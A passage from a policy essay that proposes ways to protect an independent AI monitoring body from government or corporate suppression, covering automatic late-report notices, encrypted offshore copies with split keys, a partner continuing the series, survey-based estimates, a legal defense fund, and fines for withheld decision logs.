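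The partner could run a website that automatically checks at 9:31 on each release day whether the report has appeared. If it hasn't, the site posts a notice and emails subscribers. No person decides whether to send the notice, so nobody can be pressured to withhold it. Americans only learned that their AI testing center had stopped publishing because a newspaper found out. The site might cost 5,000 a year. It will occasionally send a false alarm when a server breaks, and it can't detect a false report that comes out on time.

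Every week, the monitor sends a partner abroad an encrypted copy of its logs, visit records and code, with names and addresses removed. It splits the key between five people in different countries so that any three of them can open the copy. Two of them cannot open it under a court order, and the other three still can if two lose their parts. Argentina's courts convicted two officials of destroying public records, and a copy abroad would make such destruction pointless.

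Keeping a copy of the files abroad might cost 30,000 a year. The main objection comes from claimants, who never agreed to have their files sent there and could sometimes be identified even without their names. The founding law would have to permit the transfer, and a later government could forbid it. The copy would also receive no new files from the day of the attack.

The contract should let the partner continue the series, publishing under the monitor's name, once a report is 30 days late. This fixed deadline protects the partner from accusations of taking sides. In this case, the partner would calculate the missing figure from the copy, because the logs for that quarter had already arrived.

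There would be no logs for the next quarter, so the partner would need its own survey of officials. Sending out 1,000 questionnaires a quarter at 40 each would cost 160,000 a year, and a part-time researcher would cost another 40,000. Suppose the survey has been running 3 points below the monitor's figure and now shows 50 percent. The partner would estimate the monitor's share at 53 percent. The survey has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the 3-point gap, if measured only once, has one of about 1.65, so the combined error is √(1.6² + 1.65²), or about 2.3 points. The true figure would probably lie between 48 and 58 percent. Measuring the gap for four quarters would narrow the range to between 49 and 57, which is a good reason to start the survey early.

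The estimate assumes the gap stays the same after the attack, but frightened officials may answer differently. The partner may also lose interest or run out of money, so the monitor should pay it two years in advance.

The law should make the government pay the legal costs of the monitor's head, but a government that wants a conviction can delay the payments. A separate legal defense fund of 300,000, held by a professional association abroad, would cover one person for five years at 60,000 a year. According to Wasserstein, there were seven cases against Georgiou and his colleagues. If prosecutors charged three of the monitor's staff at once, the fund would last only 20 months. Critics will ask why a public body sets money aside to defend itself against criminal charges, so the fund should publish its rules and require repayment on the same condition as the government's cover.

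Together these arrangements would cost 235,000 a year, about 6 percent of the monitor's budget of 4 million, plus a one-time cost of 300,000. The notice and the rule on who speaks are the cheapest, and a small monitor could adopt both in a week.

### Penalties for suppressing findings about AI

The IMF could censure Argentina because IMF members must supply accurate data. No lender or treaty body has comparable power over a government that suppresses findings about AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to report on how they apply it but sets no fines. The White House broke no outside body's rules when it told its testing center to stop publishing.

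The agreements of September 2026 do not fill the gap. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could find out that it had buried an unwelcome result, which would be an improvement on what outsiders can see now. But a company that ignored the auditor would risk bad publicity but not a fine, and the accord does not cover the government's conduct. According to Axios, the dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced the same month is a channel for talks and for warnings about incidents.

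EU law comes closest to penalizing companies, since the AI Act allows fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information. Under a similar power in competition law, the Commission fined a fragrance company €15.9 million in 2024 for deleting phone messages during an inspection, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information*. An AI company that deleted logs a regulator had asked for could face a similar fine. But a company that shelved its own economists' paper on job losses would break no rule, because nobody had asked for the paper.

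Until an outside body can impose penalties, a country would have to write its own into law. The EU's formula is hard to copy, since a hidden fall in human influence has no value in euros, but a law could fine the welfare department or its supplier for each decision whose log is missing after 30 days. At 20 per decision, the fine for the 40,000 logs that two regions withheld in the earlier example would be 800,000 a quarter. Because the fine would depend on whether the logs were delivered and not on the monitor's figure, it would give nobody a reason to change the result. It would work better against the supplier than against the department. Fining the department would only move public money from one account to another, and the government it belongs to could ask parliament to repeal the law.
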